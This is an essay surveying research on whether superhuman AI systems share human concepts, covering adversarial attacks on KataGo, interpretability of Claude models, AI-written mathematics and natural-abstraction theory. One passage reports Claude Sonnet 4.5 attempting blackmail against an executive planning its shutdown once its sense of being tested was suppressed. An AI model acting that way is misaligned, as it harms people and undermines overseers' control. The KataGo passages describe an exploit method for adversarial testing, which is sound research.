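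Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights, and during games it could only place stones or pass. The first version won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this strategy with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained a new adversary against the protected version.

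The new adversary exploits a much more serious weakness by luring KataGo into building a large group of stones in a closed ring, then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't save the group in time and loses it. When the protected KataGo played without search, the adversary won all 1,048 games. When it examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary still won 95.7% of games. Against the unprotected KataGo, the adversary won 72% of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

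Training the adversary to beat KataGo took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary plays Go badly overall, and human amateurs beat it. But human experts can learn its strategy and have used it to beat KataGo and several other superhuman programs without a computer's help.

The natural interpretation is that KataGo's concept of a living group agrees with the human one on ordinary shapes but not on rings. As an invented example, suppose a network counts a group's eyes by passing a signal from each eye along the chain, stone to stone, and adding up the signals that reach each stone. In a straight chain with one eye at its end, every stone receives one signal, so the count is correctly 1. If the chain closes into a ring, the signal from the same eye arrives from both directions, so the count is 2 and the network treats a group in danger as alive. The real cause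 of KataGo's mistake may be different, since the games show its behaviour but not which internal variable went wrong.

A probe would be unlikely to reveal such a flaw. If dangerous rings appeared in one position in 100,000, a probe for living groups could be wrong about all of them and still be 99.999% accurate. Self-play is also a poor way to find the flaw, because both sides share it and neither has learned to exploit it. The translation theorems were also weak on rare cases.

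Defences have helped only partly. KataGo's developer added positions from these attacks to its training, but Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted. The developer later added positions from further attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers then retrained an earlier adversary, which beat the updated KataGo in 56% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The retrained adversary used a bigger, more oblong ring.

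The lower win rate suggests that training on attacks makes KataGo harder to beat. But KataGo seems to have learned about the particular rings in its training data rather than the general fact that a ring can be captured like any other group, since an attack with a bigger ring still worked. The hand-written rule about passing worked better against the first attack because Go has an exact definition of territory that is safe even if its owner keeps passing, but no one can write such a rule for "this person is unharmed".

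### Why the two games give different answers

In chess, researchers found human concepts they could read and unfamiliar ones that seemed teachable, while in Go they found a basic concept that fails on rare positions. The researchers tested different things, so these results don't show that chess programs think more like people than Go programs do. McGrath and colleagues used positions from human games, which are ordinary almost by definition, and nobody in either AlphaZero study trained an adversary to find positions where a probe and the human concept disagree. Wang and colleagues did that kind of search in Go. They also cite a similar attack that won 90% of games against a Go-playing copy of AlphaZero when the copy used its network alone, and 65% when it examined 800 positions per move.

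Chess networks can also do badly in unfamiliar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) discusses a network that plays at grandmaster level without any search. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, it plays at close to amateur level. The pieces move the same way, so much of what the network had learned must have depended on the usual starting position. The network learned to copy Stockfish's evaluations, so AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself, might do better.

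The two games also differ in that AlphaZero's move was good and KataGo's play was a mistake. AlphaZero put its bishop on an odd square, which was better than the move chosen by the grandmaster who worked on that puzzle. KataGo neglected its ring of stones when human players could see the danger. To someone watching, both would look like a superhuman program making a strange move. One can tell them apart only by playing the position out, which works because the rules of both games settle who has won.

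### What carries over to general systems

Board games are an unusually good place to look for shared concepts. A chess program and its opponent use the same 64 squares and the same pieces, and both play to win. The rules define check, capture and checkmate, so any strong player has to keep track of them. Unlike a gas, chess has no level of detail below the pieces, so a chess program can't replace them with finer objects.

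The rules also never change. A concept such as "the queen can be taken" will mean the same thing in any future game, however strong the players become. A general superhuman system would act in a world where new kinds of things appear, including some it made itself. Many of the concepts that people care about, unlike check in chess, are also not defined by rules. For example, two doctors can examine the same patient and reasonably disagree about whether a treatment did harm.

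For these reasons, finding human concepts in AlphaZero is only weak evidence that we will find them in a general system. The failure in Go is more worrying because the same advantages didn't prevent it. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, since it is far above human level and trained against an opponent that was always looking for weaknesses. Go has simple rules, but so many possible positions that no program can train on more than a tiny fraction of them. A general system would have to handle far more situations, usually without an opponent to exploit its mistakes during training. It might still do better if more varied training taught it more general concepts, but KataGo shows that superhuman performance alone doesn't make a concept robust.

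## Concepts inside the language models of 2025 and 2026

A chess program plays one game, but a large language model can be given almost any task that can be described in words. The latest models outperform nearly everyone at some of these tasks. They are the nearest available evidence of what general superhuman systems would be like, though they aren't such systems themselves.

### Where language models outperform people

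Research mathematics is the best example. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had once tried and failed to disprove it. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten more long-standing problems. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

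The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took about three hours of computing each at the level of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI therefore considered the model's work worth publishing on about 9% of the problems. Even if a fair number of the results turn out to be wrong, no human mathematician works that fast across so many fields.

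Language models also make mistakes that a careful schoolchild would avoid. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a transcript in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 works on a geometry problem whose answer is 24. The model repeatedly derives 24 but keeps writing 48, which it gives as its final answer.

The interpretability results below don't come from the models that did this mathematics. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the work on new words used Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google.

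### Reading a model's state as a list of words

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token of a text, and every layer updates that list. A fixed matrix then turns the last layer's numbers into a score for each possible next token. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know what the numbers in a middle layer would lead the model to output, either immediately or later.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from small nudges. If one number in a middle layer rises slightly, the numbers in the final layer change slightly, both for that token and for all later ones. The table of all these effects is called the Jacobian. The researchers averaged it over many positions in a thousand texts to get one matrix J for each layer. If h is the list of numbers at some point in that layer, then

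scores = W · norm(J h),

where norm rescales the numbers. The highest scores give a short list of words that this internal state tends to make the model say.

In a text about how many legs an animal has, a nudge towards "spider" also makes the model more likely to output "8". Few of the thousand texts are about legs, so averaging over them mostly removes this effect but keeps the effect on the word "spider".

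For example, neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor its answer mentions a spider, but "spider" appears on the list in the middle layers. When Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. The lists are mostly noise in the first third of the network and just predict the next token in the last few layers.

### Whether the model uses the words

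Each token has its own direction in a layer's numbers, so researchers can swap the amounts of "spider" and "ant" without changing anything else. The model then answers 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with such an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

To check whether the "spider" direction simply contains some "8", Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, so the model does seem to work out the animal first and use it to find the number of legs.

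A single exchange can also change the model's answers to many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" inside the model changes its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Exchanges worked in 42 of 48 cases for facts about countries, but in none of 48 for relations between small numbers. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or its internal representations of numbers don't match the words for them.

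Some concepts that matter for oversight can also be read from a model and affect what it does. One is Sonnet 4.5's concept of a test. In one evaluation, the model had the opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Without intervention, it said in its reasoning that the scenario was a test 71% of the time, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test 3% of the time and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

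Some of these concepts also carry over between languages. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long". Similarly, other researchers cited in the paper decoded English-like intermediate steps from text in other languages. This is decent evidence that the model has a concept of size that isn't specific to one language. It doesn't show how much of the model's knowledge works this way, or whether larger models share more between languages.

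A model that uses a concept for one task may not use it for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently represents the language in at least two ways, and only one of them affects its answers to questions. An overseer who tested the concept only by asking questions would be misled about what controls the writing.

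One experiment bears on Wentworth's claim that concepts are roughly discrete. Researchers mixed the input numbers that represent two country names and gave the model the blend. In the early layers, the model's internal state reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it was nearly always close to the state for one country or the other. This fits Wentworth's claim, but countries are an easy case because nothing lies halfway between France and China. A blend of "red" and "orange" would be a better test because there are shades between them.

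### How much of the model the words cover

At any one point in the network, about 25 word directions are active at above-chance levels. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of states that can be built from a few word directions the J-space, and they measured its share of the model's activity in several ways:

| What the researchers measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Variation in the model's internal numbers that word directions explain, beyond what random directions would | At most 10% |
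| Variation in the model's representation of a named concept | 6–7% |
| Variation in its representation of an unspoken middle step | About 10–15% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder that line up with a few word directions, leaving out those that only produce the next token | At most about 15% |

Even a method that describes the state in short phrases instead of single words leaves most of it unexplained. In Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variation, after a rescaling that gives all directions equal weight.

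The small part of the representation that words do cover has a large effect on the model's answers. The researchers split the representation of each unspoken middle step into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the outside part. The 28% rate fell to 6% when they also stopped the outside part from acting through the J-space.

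Anthropic's researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at every position, across a band of layers. The model did almost as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero when the band was wide, and its translation and sonnet writing fell well below the level of Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says in its summary that the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does, such as speaking fluently and using correct grammar.

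Many of the features outside the J-space are mundane and easy to describe, so it would be a mistake to conclude that 90% of the model consists of alien concepts. One feature responds to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and another to section headings in papers. People understand these concepts but have no single word for them. The lens can also miss a concept that has a word. In one case, a sentence in the past tense strongly activated a separate probe for tense, but "past" ranked far down the lens's list.

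### Why a search for labelled concepts finds labelled concepts

Suppose a model has 100 internal concepts, and people could describe 70 of them. A researcher applies a method that always returns a list of words for each concept. The words are right for those 70. For 20 of the other 30, the words look random, so the researcher dismisses them as noise. For the last 10, some human word happens to be close enough to look plausible, so the researcher writes it down. The researcher's catalogue then has 80 entries, all with human labels.

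Now suppose a second model has 100 concepts, only 40 of which people could describe. Another 40 look like noise and are left out of the catalogue, and the remaining 20 get a plausible but wrong label. The catalogue then has 60 entries, a third of them mislabelled. Every entry has a human label, just as in the first model's catalogue, although the two models are very different.

Linear probes have the same problem, because the researcher chooses the concept before looking. Sparse autoencoders are better in this respect, since they find directions without labels. But somebody then has to describe each direction, and can nearly always come up with some description.

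The best place to look for concepts without labels is therefore in what a method fails to explain. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't make sense of some of the lens's lists. They don't know whether these lists are noise, concepts that need more than one word, or real content that people fail to recognize, and they haven't counted them systematically. A count would be useful, though it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

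The percentages in the table can't substitute for one, because they measure variation rather than concepts. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation but still controls many of the model's answers, so an alien concept could also account for little of the variation and be important. But a large unexplained remainder could be entirely grammar and noise.

The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that little of importance was happening outside the J-space in those experiments. However, the questions were about things like spiders and countries, chosen because they have names. A fairer test would first find the directions that most affect the model's behaviour on hard problems, whatever they represent, and then ask people to describe them. The search for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero was closer to such a test.

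The J-space may also consist of words because the model produces only words. Gurnee and colleagues predict that language models able to generate images might develop a visual part of their workspace. If they're right, a superhuman system that mostly controlled machinery might have much less in its workspace that anyone could read as words.

### New words for a model's concepts

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a made-up word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model, and put it in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". They trained only the numbers that represent this word, using 2,100 examples of the kind of answer it should produce.

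This worked well for most of the seven simple concepts tested. For example, Gemma's answers normally averaged about 43 sentences, while the training examples for one new word averaged 1.2. The word closed 98% of that gap. The average across all seven concepts was 92%.

The researchers then asked Gemma what its new words meant, though it had never been given a definition of any of them. To check each explanation, they substituted it for the new word in a request and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. Full descriptions, which a stronger model had summarized from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 39% for the best single-word synonym.

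Some of Gemma's synonyms were strange, such as "lack" for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced Gemma's answers from about 43 sentences to 16, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A synonym that works on both models could show agreement between them that people don't share. But both are Google models, and a person asked for "a lack answer" might well write something short too.

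A description can score well on the check of Gemma's explanations without matching the concept. For the word that meant an incorrect answer, the description scored 127%, better than the training examples themselves. Yet it consisted of instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters, or to refuse to engage with the question. A string of random characters scores highly as a wrong answer, but it isn't what most people mean by one.

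The researchers also supply the concepts in these experiments through examples, so the experiments don't discover concepts. The most interesting exception is a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. The stronger model's probabilities define this property, and people have no word for it. With the new word, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it saw five examples in the prompt instead. So a model can learn a word for a property that people can measure but not easily describe.

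In principle, researchers could do this with a direction inside a model that nobody can label. They could collect answers in which the direction is active, train a new word on them, and ask the model to explain the word. They would still need a good way to tell a correct explanation from an incorrect one that has a similar effect.

### What a checked proof shows

A proof is valid or not whatever concepts its author had, so mathematics might seem to avoid the problem of labels. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This check is useful because the manuscripts can contain errors. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

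A Lean proof builds everything from definitions that people can inspect, so a valid one shows that the argument can be expressed in human terms, but not that the model used human concepts to find it. In the earlier example of the robot on nine tiles, Alice thinks in rows and columns, and Bob thinks in diagonals. If Bob proves something about the diagonal that contains tiles 1, 6 and 8, he can translate the proof for Alice by replacing each mention of the diagonal with "row 1 and column 1, or row 2 and column 3, or row 3 and column 2". The translated proof uses only Alice's concepts, and she can check every line, but she might still find it unreadable and would have no idea why anyone thought of it.

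Some mathematicians have also found OpenAI's papers hard to understand. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal editor. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, which covers a meeting of mathematicians at the Royal Society on 29 October, describes recent AI papers as almost impenetrable to human minds.

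The proof that people have been trying to understand may not be the one that a computer has verified. In September, OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

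Bad writing or sheer length would explain all this just as well as alien concepts would. OpenAI says it has a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. A proof that long would be hard to follow even if every idea in it were familiar.

There is also some evidence that the models use human ideas. Scientific American reports that experts recognized ideas from recent papers, used without proper credit, in two of the most exciting results from August. It's less clear what the model's own work looked like, because people helped write those manuscripts, according to an OpenAI statement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People also edited at least one of the October papers, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it more readable.

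Even if every paper contained clear human ideas, this would be weaker evidence for universality than human concepts in AlphaZero, because language models learn from human writing and could have copied them. Labels also re-enter indirectly, because people posed the problems. If a model had concepts useful mainly for questions no mathematician has thought to ask, solved human problems would be unlikely to reveal them.

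The model's reasoning would be more informative than its finished proofs, but OpenAI has published only abridged summaries of it for 10 of the 372 groups of results. Mathematicians could instead search the Lean files for long expressions that recur in many proofs and have no standard name. Similarly, if Alice noticed that the same clause about rows and columns kept appearing in Bob's proof, she could name it and make the proof much shorter. The expressions mathematicians found would be good candidates for concepts that people lack and could learn, though finding them wouldn't prove that the model thinks in those terms.

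## Competing explanations of shared concepts and what each predicts

Language models may have copied their human concepts from human writing, but AlphaZero saw no human games, so it must have got its chess concepts some other way. The resemblance between people and today's machines could therefore have several causes, which lead to different predictions. If the resemblance comes from human data, it may disappear when developers change the data, but if it comes from physics, it should last.

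### Concepts from the world

Wentworth calls one part of his research "territory-first". The territory is the physical world, and a mind's concepts are its map of that world. The translation theorems he proved with Lorell are the mathematical core of this view, but *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) argues for it with the example of a gas. The motion of the individual molecules soon becomes unpredictable, and only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box remain useful for prediction. Wentworth claims that this holds equally for a human, an alien and a superintelligence, because it depends on the gas and not on the observer.

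A rough calculation shows why capability helps so little here. Suppose each collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities by 100. A molecule in ordinary air has about 7 billion collisions a second, so an observer who knows every velocity to one part in 10³⁰ will lose track of the molecules after 15 collisions, or about two nanoseconds. An observer a trillion times more precise will lose track only six collisions later, which is less than a nanosecond.

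This is a strong argument about gases. However, Wentworth acknowledges that we can learn from natural latents what information distant parts of a system share, but much less about how a mind would represent that information or about the laws that connect one variable to another. A commenter on the post objects that concepts such as love and humour depend on the kind of mind that has them, so they may come naturally to humans and not to AI. The gas argument doesn't answer this objection, because no conserved quantity corresponds to humour.

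### Concepts from similar learning

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, offers a less ambitious explanation, based on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies despite very different ancestors, because both need to swim fast without wasting energy. Squid hunt in the same water but look nothing like them, because that shape depends on having a backbone. Similarly, learners should arrive at the same concepts if they face similar pressures in similar environments, and if their designs allow similar solutions.

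On this account, the most universal pressure is the need to compress. An atom-by-atom description of an apple has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but a mind that treats the apple as one object often needs only a few numbers, such as its position and momentum. The post's account therefore predicts that aliens will have arithmetic, geometry and some concept of an object. It also predicts "container" and "tool" if the aliens live at roughly our scale, and "money" and "promise" if they study Earth or learn from human data.

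People disagree about how far this differs from Wentworth's view. A commenter who favours natural abstractions replied that the pressures that matter are nearly universal, because every learner needs to predict well and has limited time and memory. The commenter said that if learners had to share more than that to form the same concepts, the natural abstraction hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting. The disagreement is therefore about whether a very capable learner's concepts still depend on its goals, senses and architecture.

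*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that an agent's goals affect which abstractions it forms, and illustrates this with an imaginary game. Each player can move a cursor around a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels and flip the color of the pixel under it. One player scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Another scores a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the middle. Both see the whole grid, but neither has enough memory for a separate rule about every pixel.

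The post expects the first player to learn "top half" and "bottom half", and the second to learn "rim" and "middle". The top half contains 10 of the 20 rim pixels and 8 of the 16 middle ones, so knowing that a pixel is on the rim doesn't help in guessing whether it's in the top half. The players have the same world, the same view of it and the same memory limit, but they would learn unrelated concepts because they have different goals.

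Two replies in the comments limit what follows from the game. One defender of natural abstractions said that convergence should happen only among agents with fairly general abilities, and flipping pixels doesn't require them. A highly capable agent could do without the natural concepts, but it would need enormous amounts of computation or data instead. Another commenter imagined both players on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other and would learn the other's concepts to do so. A superhuman system that deals with people would have the same reason to learn human concepts, but it might use them only to predict people and use other concepts to make its own plans.

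The defender also said it would count against the natural abstraction hypothesis if capable, general agents with different goals or constraints failed to converge. This makes the hypothesis testable, at least in principle, but supporters could still dismiss any particular failure by saying that the agents weren't general enough.

### Concepts from human data

The most mundane explanation for shared concepts is that people made the training data. Photographers take pictures of things that interest people, and cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see. Writers divide the world into cars, weddings and diseases because those categories matter to them. When a vision model and a language model both learn "car", they may just be recovering a category that people put into both the photographs and the text. Adding satellite pictures and medical scans broadens the data, but people also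 designed the satellites and scanners and chose where to point them.

This explanation needs no assumptions about physics. It also fits the earlier finding by Muttenthaler and colleagues that a vision network's training data and objective affected its match with human similarity judgements much more than its architecture did. The concepts AlphaZero shares with humans are harder to explain this way, although its designers did encode the piece types in its input.

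People photograph dogs as whole objects partly because dogs move as whole objects, so human data may carry concepts that people got from the world. If it does, a system that never saw human data could find the same concepts; otherwise, it probably wouldn't. We can't tell which is true from the fact that today's networks copied "dog" from us.

### Three changes in training

Developers may train future systems with much more reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its results instead of from examples. They may also use more machine-generated data, or sensors unlike human eyes and ears. The table shows what each explanation implies for a superhuman system trained in these ways. Some entries are inferences, because the people who hold these views haven't addressed every case.

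| Main source of shared concepts | More reinforcement learning | Machine-generated data | Non-human sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | Sharing persists if the tasks require general abilities | Sharing persists if the data still reflect the world | Sharing persists, but may require a more capable learner |
| Similar learning | Depends on whether the rewards favour the same distinctions | Depends on whether the learner still has to solve similar problems | Persists for objects and numbers, but less for concepts tied to sight |
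| Human data | Fades as rewards replace human examples | Persists while machines imitate people, and fades when they record their own experiments | Fades for anything people haven't described |

Defenders of natural abstractions have a good example in infrared light and radio waves, which people can't see but which became useful human concepts as people grew more capable. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the counterexample of a system with a black-and-white camera, which wouldn't form a concept of blue. A capable system could presumably build a prism and discover wavelengths. It could then define "blue", but would have no reason to put the boundaries where human eyes do. The human concept could be recovered from the system's knowledge, but the system wouldn't use it.

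The explanations differ most in what they predict about reinforcement learning, because it changes the learner's objective. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises the further concern that, in reinforcement learning, strong optimisation can find the cases where a system's concept differs from the human one, even though the two may agree in nearly every ordinary case. The post's main evidence for this comes from image classifiers.

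### Optimised images

Ordinary image classifiers agree with people about most natural photographs. But after a very slight change to the pixels of an apple picture, chosen by optimisation, a classifier may confidently label it a toaster when people still see an apple. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suggest that such a classifier has learned a function close to human judgement but not identical to it. An attacker, like the adversary used against KataGo, searches for the inputs where the two differ, which random test pictures rarely include.

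Fort and Lakshminarayanan think the difference arises because people see objects through constant small eye movements and at many distances and degrees of blur, not as single still frames. To imitate this, they gave a classifier four versions of each picture at once, with 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels on each side, and added random noise, small shifts, and slight changes in contrast and colour. They also combined the predictions of several layers, because an attack that changes the last layer's prediction from dog to car usually leaves the middle layers still predicting dog. Their combination rule limits the influence of any single layer that is confidently wrong.

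In the standard test, an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, or about 3%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their classifiers, which were not trained on attacked pictures, still got up to about 72% of them right on CIFAR-10, and about 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. An ordinary ensemble of ten networks got almost none right. When the researchers allowed much larger changes, the altered pictures also made sense to people. The optimisation turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the cloud's white pixels as snow, and it turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and spiky.

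*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses visual concepts as a model case. It argues that networks can learn human-like visual concepts from internet pictures, but only if their design makes them handle many scales at once.

However, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found that the robustness figures were too high. The original attacks had failed largely because the random noise and the rule for combining layers made it hard to tell which way to change the pixels. Zhang and colleagues replaced that rule with a plain average and averaged out the noise, which made the classifier much easier to attack. They then used the pictures that fooled this simplified version to attack the real one. For classifiers they trained with the publicly released code, accuracy on attacked pictures fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10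 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

These figures correct the first version of their report, in which the attack reduced accuracy to nearly zero but a bug let it change images by up to 20 times the limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documents the bug and reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger classifier.

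Fort also questions whether every successful attack is a failure. He showed a lecture audience two pictures, altered within the 3% limit, that had fooled his classifier, and gave them a short list of possible answers. Most people agreed with the classifier that an altered picture of a house showed a road and that an altered picture of the sea showed a mountain. A mistake that people also make isn't evidence that the classifier has a different concept. But Fort showed only two pictures, and the short list may have made agreement more likely. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the changes in their own attack pictures made sense to people and others didn't.

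So the design made the classifier more like people in how large changes look, but did much less to make it agree with people under small, optimised changes. Zhang and colleagues point out that robust networks often produce changes that look meaningful to people, but that networks with meaningful-looking changes aren't necessarily robust. An earlier defence, ME-Net, had the same problem. This weakens the model case in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, which describes the gain in robustness as massive.

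Training on attacked pictures has done better. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan published their results, the best network trained this way on a public leaderboard correctly classified 73.7% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures under a standard set of attacks. That fits the view that learning pressures shape concepts, because this training directly penalizes concepts that break under small changes. But people also supply part of the answer, because a picture they labeled "apple" keeps that label in training after its pixels are slightly altered.

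These results are decent evidence that neither the world nor the data alone determines a network's concepts. Networks trained on much the same photographs and labels responded to optimisation quite differently, depending on their design and training. But the results don't rule out the other explanations. A supporter of Wentworth's explanation can reply that an image classifier isn't a general agent, and that the multi-resolution design favours information visible at every scale, which is close to the redundancy that natural latents require. A supporter of the human-data explanation can point out that people took the photographs, wrote the labels and modelled the design on the human eye.

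### Molecules, proteins and galaxies

A better test of the human-data explanation uses data that nobody made for people to read or look at. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some of the models take a molecule as a string of text, others take the positions of its atoms in space, and protein models take either a sequence of amino acids or a folded structure. The researchers gave the models the same structures and measured how similar their representations were.

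Models with different kinds of input were more alike than the best-matched language and vision models in Huh and colleagues' work. For proteins, sequence models and structure models matched nearly twice as strongly as in the best cases for small molecules. Among models that predict a material's energy, the more accurate ones were more similar to the most accurate one. So the trend that Huh and colleagues found for pictures and captions isn't limited to things that people photograph and write about.

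People still influenced these data a lot. The text strings and the lists of positions both describe matter as atoms, so no model had to learn that description from scratch. Many of the models also learned from simulations based on human theories. The study compared the models only with each other, so it doesn't show whether a chemist's concepts, such as acidity, can be read from them.

The study also compares two versions of a model called MACE that have very similar architectures, one trained on small molecules and the other on materials. The small-molecule version's representation was very different from the other version's, and from those of nearly all the other models of its type trained on materials. When Edamadaka and colleagues arranged all the models in a tree by similarity, training data influenced the grouping more than architecture did.

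This result is hard to explain on the territory-first view, because the same physics governs both molecules and materials. A defender could reply that neither version was trained on data broad enough to require general concepts. The result fits the other two explanations equally well, because changing the data also changes the problem the learner has to solve.

On structures very unlike their training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. By a global measure, these representations were more similar across models than those of familiar structures, though by a nearest-neighbour measure they were less similar. High similarity can therefore be a sign that the models' representations all lack information. If current models had similar representations of things far outside human experience, that wouldn't show that a superhuman system would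 represent those things the same way.

Astronomy provides a physical reference outside the models, as *The Platonic Universe* (2025) points out, so researchers can check for agreement with the world as well as with other models. *Gestalt* (Smith and Sourav, 2026) gave galaxy images to 22 general-purpose models without retraining them, then combined the results into one list of 1,024 numbers for each image. The combination predicted the galaxies' shapes and physical properties better than every individual model on 19 of 21 measures. Some of the images came from the James Webb Space Telescope, which observes infrared light, so the models' representations were useful even for a sensor quite unlike an eye.

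Smith and Sourav treat each model as a noisy view of a common structure. On that view, combining models should cancel some of the noise. But combining would also help if the models had nothing in common, for example if one captured only a galaxy's shape and another only its colour. The results improved as the architectures became more varied, which either explanation would predict. If the models had fully converged, combining them would not have improved the results.

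*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026) measures the similarity of models' representations separately from the models' agreement on physics. It follows 36 models from layer to layer on four datasets of matched astronomical objects. The paper notes that the scientific value of similarity may depend on whether the models carry the same or complementary information.

A cleaner experiment would train one architecture on photographs of ordinary rooms and again on sonar recordings of the same rooms, with no human labels. If a linear probe could then read "chair" equally well in both networks, human photography couldn't explain the shared concept. Retraining both networks with rewards for a task unrelated to sitting would show whether the probe can still read "chair" after the objective changes. The rooms would still be full of objects designed for human use, so a forest might be a fairer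 choice.

### Physics at different scales

Physics provides an argument against a single shared set of concepts. Physicists use different theories at different scales, and these theories don't contain the same things. Newton's theory explains gravity as a force that acts across space, but Einstein's has no such force and explains gravity by mass curving spacetime. Ray optics treats light as lines and predicts infinite brightness where the lines bunch together, as on the bright curve at the bottom of a cup. Wave optics predicts finite brightness there, with fine fringes around the curve.

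Wave theory doesn't turn smoothly into ray theory either. As the wavelength shrinks towards zero, the fringes get finer but never become rays. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that explaining such patterns takes ideas from both theories. If every scale has its own concepts, a system that learned from proteins or galaxies might not need ours, and one that learned from everything might end up with a patchwork of concepts from different scales.

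Even at a single scale, some physical quantities depend on which distinctions an observer makes. Take a box with a partition in the middle and N molecules of gas, half on each side, at the same temperature and pressure. Alice thinks both sides contain the same gas, so when someone removes the partition, she says that nothing has changed. Bob can tell that the two sides contain different gases, and says that the entropy has risen by

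ΔS = Nk ln 2,

or one bit per molecule. Neither has made a mistake in applying the theory.

Wentworth's side has a good reply. Alice and Bob agree about the temperature throughout, and their disagreement about entropy has a physical basis. Bob could have got useful work out of the mixing with a membrane that lets only one of the gases through. Alice would have to learn his distinction to do the same. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, a published conversation, one participant argues more generally that concepts can be relative to an observer without being arbitrary, because "the territory constrains what sorts of things maps are like".

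The patchwork has a similar answer. An effective theory works at one scale and ignores the details below it, and different minds can share one. People who know quantum mechanics still design spectacles with ray optics, because it's accurate enough and takes far less calculation. A superhuman system that designed spectacles would presumably use ray optics too.

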